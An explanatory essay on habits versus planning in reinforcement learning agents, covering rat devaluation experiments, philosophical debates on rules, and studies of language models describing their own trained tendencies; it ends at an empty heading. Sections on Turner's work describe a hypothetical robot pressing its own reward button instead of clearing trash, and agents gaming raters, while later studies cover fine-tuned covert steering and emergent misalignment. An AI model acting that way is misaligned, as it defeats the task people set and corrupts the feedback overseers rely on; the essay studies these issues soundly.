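# Habits and planning in reinforcement learning agents, and how each behaves when conditions change

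## What habits, stored plans and planning are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions leading to higher rewards become more likely. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play chess and Go, to control robots and to shape the behaviour of language models.

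The reward determines which behaviour training strengthens, but not how the agent produces it. An agent that reliably walks to the exit of a maze may have learned a reaction for each corner, may work out at every corner where each turn would lead, or may do some of both. These possibilities are hard to tell apart while the maze stays as it was in training, but they can lead to very different behaviour once the exit moves. Psychologists faced the same question in rats, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

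### Agents, values and networks

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment (the situation it is in) and takes an action. The environment returns a reward and a new state. The reward is only for the step just taken, so an agent that considered only this reward would never give up a pawn to win a chess game. In *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, Drummond and Niv define the value of an action as the sum of future rewards the agent can expect if it takes that action in a given state.

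An agent's policy is the mapping from what it observes to the probabilities of its actions. Some agents derive their policy from estimates of each action's value, mostly taking the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the probabilities directly.

In most current agents, a neural network computes the policy, the value estimates or both. Its weights are numbers that change during training and stay fixed while the trained agent acts. Its activations are temporary values it computes for each situation, so in the maze they differ from corner to corner. If the network has some form of memory, activations can also carry information forward, such as a dead end the agent just met. An agent can therefore change what it does even while its weights are fixed.

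### Habit, stored plan, planning

A habit is a response that a situation triggers without the agent evaluating its consequences at that moment. Planning is choosing an action by forming possible courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences at the time of choice. Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, use the trip home from work as their example. Someone who has driven the same route for years can get home on habit, turning left at a familiar junction without considering where the turn leads. If the driver's partner has asked for toilet paper, habit brings the driver home without it. To get it, the driver has to plan, by thinking of the streets that pass a shop and picking one.

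A third possibility is a stored plan, which is a sequence of future actions held in memory and carried out later, with or without being checked again. Suppose the driver works out the detour at the office, memorises it as "left, second right, straight on to the shop", and then just follows it. The driver evaluated the consequences at the office rather than at the junction.

A passenger may not be able to tell whether a driver is following a stored plan or a habit. One way to find out is to start the driver a block away from the expected spot. A driver acting from habit responds to the junction in view and makes the turn associated with it. A driver following a stored plan without checking it turns left because left is next in the sequence, and ends up in the wrong street. A driver who checks each turn against a map before making it is planning again, regardless of the memorised sequence.

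Stored sequences need not come from planning, either. Drummond and Niv mention an agent that recalls a past episode and repeats its actions, perhaps favouring episodes that brought more reward. They think this suits tasks the agent has met only a few times. In *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues describe a model that combines the categories. In this model, a goal-directed controller launches a whole chunk of actions, and the agent does not assess outcomes within the chunk. For example, a driver who means to stop at the dry cleaner's on the way to work may drive straight to work instead. The model's proposers call the chunk a habit, though it fits the definition of a stored plan at least as well.

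How fluently an agent acts is a poor guide to whether it is using a habit, a stored plan or planning. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, Garr and Delamater trained rats on a sequence of actions for 20 or 60 days and then devalued the reward. On an overall measure, both groups performed the sequence in an equally goal-directed way, so the longer training had not made it insensitive to the reward's value. Habits also need not be crude. Drummond and Niv point out that a person walking home out of habit still turns at the right corner, because the corner helps trigger the turn.

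### What "model-free" means

A world model is information an agent can use to predict which state follows from a given state and action. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent is given such a model or learns one, and searches it by imagining several courses of action, adding up the predicted rewards of each and choosing the one with the highest total.

Model-free methods do without the model. The agent tries actions and keeps a running estimate of the value of each, known as a cached value. After every action it compares what it obtained with what it had expected. What it obtained is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the state it has landed in. The difference is the reward prediction error, and the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards closing it:

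$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r + V' - Q)$$

$Q$ is the cached value of the action, $r$ is the reward, $V'$ is the value of the new state, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each experience moves the estimate.

Caching makes choice cheap, since the agent only has to compare a few stored numbers. The drawback is that each number is a total with no record of its parts. A value of 10 might stand for one large meal or for ten small ones in ten different places. If one of those places closes, the agent cannot subtract its share, because the algorithm never stored the breakdown. Drummond and Niv stress that even a change the agent has heard about, such as a roadblock, cannot enter the cached values until the agent experiences the prediction errors itself. (Intermediate schemes exist, such as the successor representation, which stores what tends to follow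 separately from what it is worth.)

A cached value therefore looks very much like a habit, and according to Kool and colleagues, a central tenet of the modern theory is that the brain's habit system uses the model-free strategy. Watson and colleagues report that Miller and others object to this view because a model-free agent still chooses by value, whereas a true habit forms through repetition alone and involves no value. They add that Miller's alternative lacks direct experimental evidence.

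Equating "model-free" with "habit" has a different weakness when the agent is a neural network. The argument about inflexibility fits an agent that stores its values in a table and simply looks them up. Kool and colleagues note that the cache can also be a function approximator, which in current agents is usually a neural network. A network with many layers, or one that feeds its activations back into itself, performs a long computation between observation and action. Training reinforces outputs that earn reward, however the network computes them. If part of the computation amounts to comparing possible futures, and this earns more reward, training can strengthen that part like any other.

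The terms "model-free" and "model-based" are therefore best used only to say whether an agent was trained with an explicit world model. They describe the method and the architecture, not what the network learns to compute. Researchers have to look inside the network to find that out, as they have done with agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Even a model-based agent does not necessarily plan, since it can act on a cached response without using its world model.

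### Outcome devaluation in rats

The psychologist Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response, but that the reward is not part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman held that animals learn what their actions lead to. Either theory can explain why a rat presses a lever for food. To distinguish between them, experimenters use outcome devaluation, in which they make a reward worthless after training and check whether the animal still works for it.

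In the first attempts with lever-pressing rats, between 1974 and 1980, the rats went on pressing, which supported Thorndike. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe a 1981 experiment by Adams and Dickinson that found the opposite. Hungry rats earned one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, by pressing a lever, and received the other kind free. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds. When the lever was returned, rats pressed it less if the illness had followed the pellet they used to earn than if it had followed the free one.

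Adams followed this up in 1982 by varying the amount of training, in an experiment that Nelson (2006) describes in detail in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*. Every lever press delivered food, and the rats earned either 100 or 500 rewards. Half of each group then ate the food and received injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until they had an aversion to the food. The other half received harmless saline and still liked the food. Adams then gave all the rats the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing. Among the rats that had earned 100 rewards, those with the aversion pressed significantly less than those without. Among the rats that had earned 500, the aversion made no detectable difference.

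The food must be withheld in that test because the nauseating pellets would have weakened even a pure habit by punishing each press. Without them, a rat can press less only by combining two things it learned on separate occasions, that the lever gives this food and that this food makes it ill. Adams also ran a second test in which the food did arrive, and all the rats with the aversion pressed less, however much training they had received. So the heavily trained rats had acquired the aversion, but it didn't reduce their pressing until the food was in front of them. *Stimulus control of habits* reports the same pattern in rats that had learned which of two levers to press under which signal. Devaluing the food reduced their pressing only when the food was delivered.

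In 1985 Dickinson proposed a two-process theory to explain these results. Early in training, the animal's knowledge of what an action produces controls the action. With further training, a link between the situation and the response takes over. Dickinson did not think repetition alone caused the change, and Adams's own follow-ups had already made that doubtful. Rats that pressed as many times as the 500-reward group, but earned only 100 rewards, stayed sensitive to devaluation when training took 2 days and became insensitive when it took 10. Dickinson proposed that an animal learns about consequences while it experiences its rate of reward rising and falling with its rate of work, and that this connection fades as its pressing becomes steady. This fits a 1983 result in which rats whose rewards became available only after some time had passed were insensitive to devaluation after two short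 sessions, while rats whose rewards depended on the number of presses stayed sensitive.

No fixed amount of practice turns an action into a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that pressed a lever only while a 30-second tone sounded. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, they still responded to devaluation, although about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form a habit when the lever is continuously available. Habit formation depended on how predictable the reward was. Rats formed a habit when every tone brought at least one reward, but stayed goal-directed when only half of the tones did.

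In people, the effect of extra training is much less certain. One study from 2009 found that three days of practice made volunteers insensitive to a drop in the reward's value, while one day did not. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce habits experimentally, including attempts to replicate that study. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) compared one and three days of training in 107 students, using money instead of food and turning one of the rewards into a loss. They found no effect of training length either.

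### An example with two levers

A numerical example illustrates the difference between the two kinds of agent. An agent has learned that lever L is worth 10 and lever R is worth 6, and it always presses the lever with the higher value. Each trial ends after one press, so there are no later states to consider. Then the food that L delivers becomes worthless.

A planner that someone tells about the change switches at once. Its world model has L leading to this food, the food is now worth 0, and 6 is more than 0. It need not press L even once to find out. (It does need the news. A planner with an outdated model goes on pressing L too.)

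The agent with cached values has no way to store this information. Its value for L changes only when it presses L and receives less reward than expected. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 0, each press reduces the current value by a tenth.

| Disappointing presses of L | Cached value of L | Cached value of R | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | L |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | L |
| 2 | 8.1 | 6 | L |
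| 3 | 7.29 | 6 | L |
| 4 | 6.56 | 6 | L |
| 5 | 5.90 | 6 | R |

After five presses the value of L is 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, and the agent switches. The delay depends heavily on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.01, the agent takes 51 presses to switch. The delay also depends on how bad the outcome is. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates poisoned food as a reward of −1, where good food was +1. Similarly, if pressing L gave a reward of −10, the agent would switch after three presses.

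If the agent gets no feedback, the value of L stays at 10 and the agent presses L forever. A trained network whose weights no longer change is in a similar position. It can adjust to a worse result than expected only by using information in its activations.

The example illustrates algorithms and doesn't predict how rats behave. Perez and Dickinson cite an experiment in which rats trained with two levers and two different foods remained sensitive to devaluation, even on a schedule that produces habits when there is only one lever. Real rats also get some feedback during the test without food, because they notice that nothing arrives and gradually stop pressing. Experimenters therefore compare them with rats that still like the food, whose pressing declines for the same reason.

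### What the test can and cannot establish

If an agent stops working for a spoiled reward before its action has ever produced the spoiled version, it must be using information that links the action to the outcome. A simple cache of values cannot do this. But an agent can pass this test without planning. For example, a network trained on many versions of the two-lever task, with the current worth of each food shown on a screen, could learn to press R whenever L's food is marked as bad, without comparing possible futures.

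Failing the devaluation test is harder to interpret than passing it, because the evidence for a habit is then that no difference was found. Watson and colleagues point out that an animal may also fail because it is confused, because it never learned what the lever does, or because it is trying things out once the food stops coming. Small samples can also hide a real effect. The devaluation itself may not have worked. Adams ruled this out for his rats with a second test, but it remains a problem in human studies. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that habit-like responding was more common in people for whom the devaluation had been less effective, and a reanalysis of two earlier data sets showed the same, so some of those people were probably pursuing a reward they still wanted.

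The test also does not distinguish a habit from a stored plan. An agent that makes its plan before the devaluation and does not check it again will keep pressing, just as a habitual agent would.

Classifying a whole animal or network as habitual or goal-directed may be too coarse. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment by Balleine and colleagues in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When tested full, the rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. Only their chain pulling was sensitive to the food's value, possibly because the chain is closer to the food and takes less looking ahead. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite work showing that time matters too, with people responding habitually when hurried and in a goal-directed way when they had longer to prepare.

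Animals that are insensitive to a food's value can still know what their actions produce. Nelson reports that when researchers temporarily shut down the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in heavily trained rats, the rats became sensitive to the food's value again. They had known all along what the lever produced, but something in the trained brain had kept that knowledge from affecting their response. Researchers could not have learned this from the lever-pressing data alone.

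## How a propensity can exist without a stored rule

A propensity is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across a range of situations. It is easiest to describe with a rule, such as "this agent presses the left lever whenever the red lamp is on". Even if the rule predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly, the agent may not contain the rule or anything that represents it. Training by reward can produce the tendency without storing such a rule in the agent, as a small calculation shows.

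### What a reward does to a policy

Take an agent with two actions, A and B, whose whole policy consists of one score for each. The agent turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(A) = \frac{e^{h_A}}{e^{h_A} + e^{h_B}}$$

Here $\pi(A)$ is the probability of choosing A, $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the scores, and $e$ is about 2.718. When the scores are equal, each action has a probability of 0.50.

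A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts these scores directly. After each choice it moves them in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. The direction comes from the derivative of the logarithm of $\pi(A)$, which is $1 - \pi(A)$ for A's score and $-\pi(B)$ for B's. When the agent has chosen A, the update is therefore

$$h_A \leftarrow h_A + \alpha r\,(1 - \pi(A)), \qquad h_B \leftarrow h_B - \alpha r\,\pi(B)$$

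where $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ the learning rate. Suppose both scores start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and A earns a reward of 1 while B earns nothing. The first time the agent picks A, the score of A rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the score of B falls by the same amount. The chance of A is now 0.62. The second step is smaller, about 0.19, because A has already become more likely.

| Rewarded choices of A | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of A |
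|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.44 | −0.44 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.13 | −1.13 | 0.91 |

Choosing B changes nothing, since a reward of 0 makes the whole update 0.

After ten rewards the agent picks A about nine times in ten, and two numbers are all it has stored. Neither number records that A brought a reward, or that there ever was one. The scores are not even predictions. A cached value for A would settle at 1, the reward A really brings, whereas the score has already passed 1 and would keep rising. (One odd consequence is that if A stopped paying, this bare version of the algorithm would leave the agent's preference where it was. Practical versions usually subtract the reward the agent expected, so that a disappointment pushes the score down.)

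### How the change spreads

So far the agent has only a bias towards one action. A tendency that covers many situations requires scores that depend on what the agent observes. A neural network computes these scores using weights that many situations share.

Suppose the agent sometimes sees a red lamp, sometimes sees a blue one, and sometimes hears a tone. Each cue has one weight for action A and one for action B, and an action's score is the sum of its weights for the cues present. All weights start at 0. The agent chooses A once while the red lamp and the tone are both on, and earns a reward of 1. The algorithm then raises the A-weights of both cues by 0.25 and lowers their B-weights by 0.25. The next time the red lamp and the tone occur together, the chance of A is 0.73. With only one cue, only one pair of weights would have changed, and the chance would be 0.62.

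The agent has never encountered the red lamp without the tone, but its probability of choosing A when the red lamp appears alone has risen from 0.50 to 0.62, because the reward changed some of the weights used in that situation. With the blue lamp alone, the probability is still 0.50.

This is how one rewarded choice can become a tendency across situations. The tendency spreads to situations that share weights with the original one, whether or not the features they share had anything to do with the reward. For example, if the reward depended only on the tone, the agent would still lean towards A when it saw the red lamp without the tone, until further experience corrected it.

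With three cues, a reader could fairly call the red lamp's weights a rule in numerical form. That description doesn't fit a large network, because each weight affects many responses and each response depends on many weights. A person can still summarize the network's behavior in a sentence, but would not find a part of the weights that corresponds to that sentence.

### The chess program and its queen

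Philosophers argued over the same gap between how a system is described and what it contains long before large networks existed. Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) argued that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like representations in the head. Daniel Dennett reviewed the book in "A Cure for the Common Code?", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* reprints a famous passage from the review. In it, the designer of a chess program criticized a rival program by telling Dennett that "it thinks it should get its queen out early."

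The remark was useful because it let an opponent count on chasing that queen around the board. The program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Dennett called such features emergent in an innocent sense, meaning that they result from the computations the engineers did write.

Dennett doesn't explain how this tendency arose, but one plausible mechanism is that the program gives a position extra points for every square its pieces attack. A queen in the middle of an empty board attacks 27 squares and a knight only 8, so moves that free the queen would tend to score well. The programmer would have written only a rule for counting squares, and the early queen moves would follow from that rule, the shape of the board and the way queens move.

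Chess programs of the period planned, choosing moves by searching ahead through possible continuations. A planner can have a propensity without a stored rule, as a side effect of how it evaluates the positions it reaches in its search. Such a propensity is therefore not the same thing as a habit.

### Why a list of rules would not be enough

Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that stored rules cannot in general explain skilled behaviour. He rejected what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that an action is intelligent because the agent first consulted the relevant truths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gilbert Ryle*, he objected that consulting truths is itself something one can do well or badly. If doing it well required a prior consultation, that consultation would require another, and the agent would never act.

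Hertzberg (2023) gives an everyday example in *Acting Automatically*. To follow instructions that involve a screwdriver, a person has to know what a screw is and how to use the tool. If that skill also came from instructions, the person would need further instructions to apply those, and so on without end.

A well-known precursor of this argument is Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, but not the conclusion Z that follows from them. Achilles asks it to accept a further statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has Achilles write C down, but still does not accept Z. It then wants a statement D linking A, B and C to Z, and then a statement E. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles's notebook is nearly full and the Tortoise still hasn't accepted Z.

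In Lewis Carroll's story, every statement the Tortoise asks for is true, but none supplies the missing step from premises to conclusion. Ryle retold the story with a pupil who accepts each rule in theory but fails to apply it. In the passage that *Ryle's Lewis Carroll Argument* (2012) reproduces, he concluded that knowing a rule of inference means knowing how to move from some facts to others, not knowing one more fact. Critics reply that calling this a skill does little to explain how a reasoner exercises it.

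In a machine, at least, the regress stops at the mechanism that carries out the rules. A processor carries out an instruction because of how its circuits work, without needing a second instruction to obey the first. Similarly, the two-action agent chooses the action with the higher score more often because of its softmax step, not because it looks up a rule telling it to. Even if someone found a list of rules in a network's weights, something else in the network would have to apply them, and that part would have tendencies of its own.

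Ryle also thought that rules usually come after the practice they describe. Aristotle, for example, could extract the rules of reasoning only because people were already applying them.

The Stanford entry argues that Ryle was not trying to translate mental terms into lists of "if this happens, the agent will do that", although he is commonly read that way. No such list could be complete, because a slight change of circumstances can upset any item on it. For example, an agent that presses A under the red lamp may not do so if an alarm is also ringing. Ascribing a disposition such as vanity, or a liking for red lamps, therefore commits the speaker to something about cases nobody has tried, which past behaviour alone does not settle.

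### Fodor's reply

Fodor, like many of Ryle's successors, wanted internal causes. He answered Dennett by restricting his theory to "core cases", in which a thought has an effect in a mental process, and his slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but they have probably never considered the matter, and it would be odd to insist that they had always stored a sentence about it. Once someone raises the question and the belief starts to play a part in reasoning, Fodor's theory requires a representation.

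The queen is a harder case than the elephants. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998), the older version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, points out that the program's tendency affects its moves in every game, whether or not anyone asks about it. The usual reply separates a program from its data. The data, such as the position on the board, have to be explicit because the program manipulates them. The rules for manipulating them can be built into the way the machine works, and some must be, since no computing device can represent every rule it follows. The chess program never consults a rule about bringing out the queen, so Fodor's theory does not predict that it stores one.

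After this exchange, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that a system can reliably act as if it followed a rule that it does not represent. Fodor's claim is about what the system reasons about. It implies that if a network plans, its activations should represent the outcomes it is comparing, and changing those representations should change its choice. A network that acts from habit need not represent outcomes, and neither kind of network needs a sentence stating its overall tendency.

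### A common cause behind many responses

Gareth Evans and Martin Davies tried to define tacit knowledge, something between storing a rule and merely behaving in line with one.

Evans began by separating it from belief. Wright (1986) recounts his example of a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. It is natural to say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but Evans warned against taking this literally, since a belief works together with desires and intentions to produce behaviour. A person who believes that a mushroom is poisonous can avoid it, warn a friend about it or slip it into an enemy's soup. A bare disposition to avoid it does none of the rest. (Rats may be an unlucky choice of animal here. In the devaluation experiments by Adams, moderately trained rats with an aversion to a food also pressed the lever for it less, so the aversion did combine with something else they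 had learned.)

Davies then asked what would make a tacit rule more than an observer's summary. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, illustrates the problem with the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. Its answers may fit the rule that cats have pointy ears and the rule that cats have slit pupils equally well. Showing it an animal with floppy ears and slit pupils could separate the two rules, but the answer would only be more behaviour, and would not reveal what inside the network produces its answers.

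Davies mainly requires that responses that belong together have a common cause inside the system. Budding illustrates this with a network that completes sentences about landmarks and answers "Paris" to several differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. A single internal mechanism might produce all of these answers, or the network might have memorised an answer for each wording separately. The answers are the same either way, but the network has tacit knowledge of where the tower is only in the first case.

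Testing this requires an intervention in which the experimenter changes the suspected common cause, then checks whether all the responses that supposedly depend on it change together and whether unrelated responses stay the same. The lamp-and-tone agent gives a positive result when the experimenter resets the red lamp's weights to zero after training.

| Situation | Chance of A after training | Chance of A without the red lamp's weights |
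|---|---|---|
| Red lamp and tone | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Red lamp alone | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Tone alone | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Blue lamp alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The probabilities change in both situations with a red lamp and stay the same in the other two. Another agent has learned the same probabilities one by one and keeps a separate pair of scores for each situation. Deleting one of its red-lamp entries changes that row of the table but does not affect the other red-lamp row.

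In a real network, the experimenter has to find a candidate and then test it on situations that weren't used to find it. Making an equally large change elsewhere in the network also helps rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect. Researchers have intervened on networks that write and on networks that act, including one that runs mazes.

Budding's best evidence comes from a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues on the language model GPT-J. They changed weights in one middle layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in another city, then asked about the tower using different wording. The model's answers to most of the reworded questions changed too, while its answers about most unrelated facts stayed the same. After an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, the model gave walking directions to it that passed the Brandenburg Gate.

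Davies doubted that networks of this kind could qualify, because he also required related inputs to share an identical feature that sends them to the same mechanism. In a network, the word "coffee" produces slightly different activations in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the activations only need to be close to each other, as they are in language models. This seems right, since the requirement was meant to ensure that related inputs reach the same mechanism, and the editing results suggest that they do.

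A more serious weakness in the evidence is that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits where Meng's method had located the fact, as Hase and colleagues found in 2023. A successful edit therefore shows that changing that part of the network can control the responses, but not that the network normally produces them from there. The edits were also imperfect in both directions, perhaps because the same parts of a network take part in many computations.

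Davies's test shows whether a propensity has one common cause or several, but not whether it involves planning. A common cause can be a habit that many situations trigger or a part of the network that evaluates outcomes, and distinguishing between these requires a different test.

### Language models that describe their own tendencies

Some models can state a rule for their behaviour when asked, which is surprising if no rule is stored. In "Tell me about yourself" (January 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, meaning they trained finished models further on a narrow set of examples. The examples showed a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles, without ever describing it, yet the models could describe it afterwards.

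The method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the example answers. It uses no reward, but the arithmetic is close to the two-action agent's. Raising the probability of an example answer changes the scores exactly as a reward of 1 would if the model had chosen that answer itself. But the examples, rather than the model's own choices, determine which answers training strengthens.

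Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these set-ups with openly available models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. One model learned to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. Another learned to write code with security flaws. A third learned a game in which it had to get the other player to say a target word, "ring" or "spring", without using the word or revealing its aim. The researchers then asked the models questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", or asked for a dictionary definition of the word the model wanted the user to say.

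The researchers also tested how small a change would be enough. They froze the model's weights and trained only a small add-on called an adapter. The smallest adapter reduces one layer's activations to a single number, multiplies a fixed list of values by that number, and adds the result to the layer's output. It can therefore move the activations along only one line, whatever the text. In a further experiment, they added one fixed vector to the original model's activations, without an adapter. The figures are the proportion of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

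| Trained behaviour | Smallest adapter, one layer | Larger adapters, all layers | One added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Target word "ring" | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Target word "spring" | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The one-layer results come from whichever layer worked best, so they somewhat overstate the small adapter's performance. Still, a single direction in the activations is enough to produce most of the self-descriptions, and Davies proposes that researchers look for this kind of thing. Completing the test would require showing that the same vector also controls the gambles and the code, since these figures cover only the answers about them.

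They also suggest that a model might describe itself correctly without introspection. A push towards "risk" could make it pick the risky gamble and, separately, make it answer "risk" when asked which it prefers. This explanation is less plausible for the dictionary definitions, where the answer looks nothing like the trained behaviour. But there is little evidence of a general ability to introspect. The directions for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, and when Bozoukov and colleagues used the vector from one behaviour to elicit descriptions of the other, only about 10% to 22% of the answers were correct.

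A model's self-descriptions can also change as its tendencies change. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, makes a model toxic in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that causes this effect, then on data that reverses it. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned models did, even though the prompt contained no examples of their behaviour. The researchers conclude that asking models about themselves can yield useful safety information. A sceptic could answer that a model prone to producing harmful text will also produce harmful-sounding text about itself.

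An accurate self-report shows that training on examples of a behaviour changed more than the behaviour in those examples, but it doesn't show that the model had stored the description beforehand or that the description guides what it does. The model may form the description only when someone asks, as with the belief about elephants on Jupiter, and the description may summarise an existing practice, as Aristotle's rules did. We also can't tell from "I prefer risk" whether the model weighs up the outcomes of a gamble or reacts to how the gamble looks. None of these three studies trained models by reward, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that learn that way.

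The accuracy of a model's self-predictions is easy to overestimate. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour, and the predictions improved. But fine-tuning also changed the behaviour, so the predictions had to be compared with what each model did afterwards. On DiscrimEval, a test of discrimination in hypothetical decisions, the researchers added a second control, which predicted each model's behaviour from the average of a pool of models, without consulting that model. This prediction improved too, because fine-tuning had made the model more typical. For example, if self-predictions became 10 points more accurate and the pool average became 7 points more accurate, only 3 points could count as knowledge specific to the model.

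## The view that trained agents run on habits

The two-action agent finished its training with a strong preference for A and no record that A had ever brought a reward. Some researchers think most trained agents are like this on a much larger scale. They think training builds up tendencies that situations trigger, and that the agent acts on these tendencies rather than calculating the reward it will receive. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner is the best-known defender of this view for artificial agents. Psychologists have developed related accounts of people and other animals, with more data and more disagreement over the details.

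People who hold this view claim that past reinforcement determines what an agent pursues, and that the agent need not pursue reward itself. Hardly any of them deny that agents can plan.

### Earning reward without seeking it

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. A reward optimizer that could reach the button would press it and leave the trash on the floor. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally.

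Turner argues that training will not usually produce such a robot. The rewards strengthened the computations that led to them, which were for recognising, grasping and carrying trash. The robot may later learn that the button changes its weights. But that knowledge has never contributed to a rewarded action, so training has not strengthened any tendency to act on it. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something the agent must want.

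In the first version of the essay, Turner claimed that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner corrected this in November 2022 because it is not always true. If part of the network was active when the agent acted but made a different action more likely, the policy-gradient update weakens that part's influence. The corrected claim is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

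Turner later added that the argument is about model-free policy-gradient methods. It doesn't hold for value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table of every state's value and repeatedly passes each value back to the states that lead to it. If a very rewarding drug exists on the other side of the world, its value eventually reaches the agent's present location and the agent sets off to get it, even if it has never tried the drug. A policy-gradient agent, by contrast, learns only from what it has done. Turner's example is a bug in the game StarCraft that gives a million points for 300 exact actions in a row. The agent won't learn to exploit the bug unless it happens to perform that sequence.

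Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that such agents need not aim at reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing humans who try to maximise it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. For example, if the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training favours agents that go to red objects just as much as agents that aim at reward.

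This second reply works only while doing the task is the best way to earn reward, and critics point out that it often isn't. An agent trained on human ratings can almost always earn slightly higher ratings by working out what will impress the rater than by doing the task. Even Turner acknowledges in the essay that a broad curriculum might strengthen reward-directed thinking on every task, while strengthening each task-specific skill only on its own task.

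Turner has also withdrawn one of the original arguments, that an agent cannot learn to seek reward early in training because it hasn't yet learned that reward exists. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that this later training can strengthen. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely, but still thinks ordinary training alone will not produce it.

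### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory to explain what an agent pursues if it does not pursue reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoc, defines shards as influences on decision-making that are formed by reinforcement events and activated by context. For example, a friend's smile triggers a person's reward circuitry, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet up or tell a joke. Similar situations will then bring up similar thoughts.

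The simplest shards are habits. In Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), a baby gets a lollipop into its mouth by chance, and the sugar strengthens whatever computation moved its hand towards the bright red disk. If crying tends to bring the lollipop within view, later rewards also strengthen the crying, and the two reactions join into a chain. Udell describes this kind of circuit as a behavioural sequence that an observation sets off, not a planner.

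Larger shards can use a shared world model. Udell describes someone who turns down their top-choice law school because its environment would strengthen an egoistic streak they dislike in themselves. According to the theory, the person's other values lead them to avoid experiences that would reinforce the egoistic one. A habit cannot produce this choice, because the choice depends on predicting how a future environment will change the person.

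Proponents also describe shards that make "bids" to a planner instead of selecting actions directly. "Bids" is a metaphor for influence over which plans the planner considers and how it ranks them. Seeing a juice pouch might activate a shard that recalls the taste of juice, because recalling it has led to plans that ended in juice. The recall is a habit, but the planner then evaluates the options as usual.

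Shard theory is about where an agent's preferences come from and when they operate, and it leaves room for planning. Udell contrasts it with the view that a trained agent always pursues reward, and with the view that it ends up with a single goal, picked more or less at random from the things that accompanied reward in training. Shard theorists expect many such goals, each active only in some situations.

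Much of the support for the theory comes from humans, whom Udell treats as reinforcement learning agents, with the neocortex as the trained network and older brain regions supplying the reward. Critics doubt the comparison because fear of death and concern for one's children don't look like by-products of a simple reward signal. One critic has also argued from the heritability of human values that genes do much more than set up the reward circuitry. Defenders answer that any artificial agent's code also contains many parts besides the reinforcement learning algorithm, and it is still a reinforcement learning agent. Even if they are right, the more these other parts contribute to what people value, the less we can learn from human values about what reward alone does to a network.

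### The maze and the cheese

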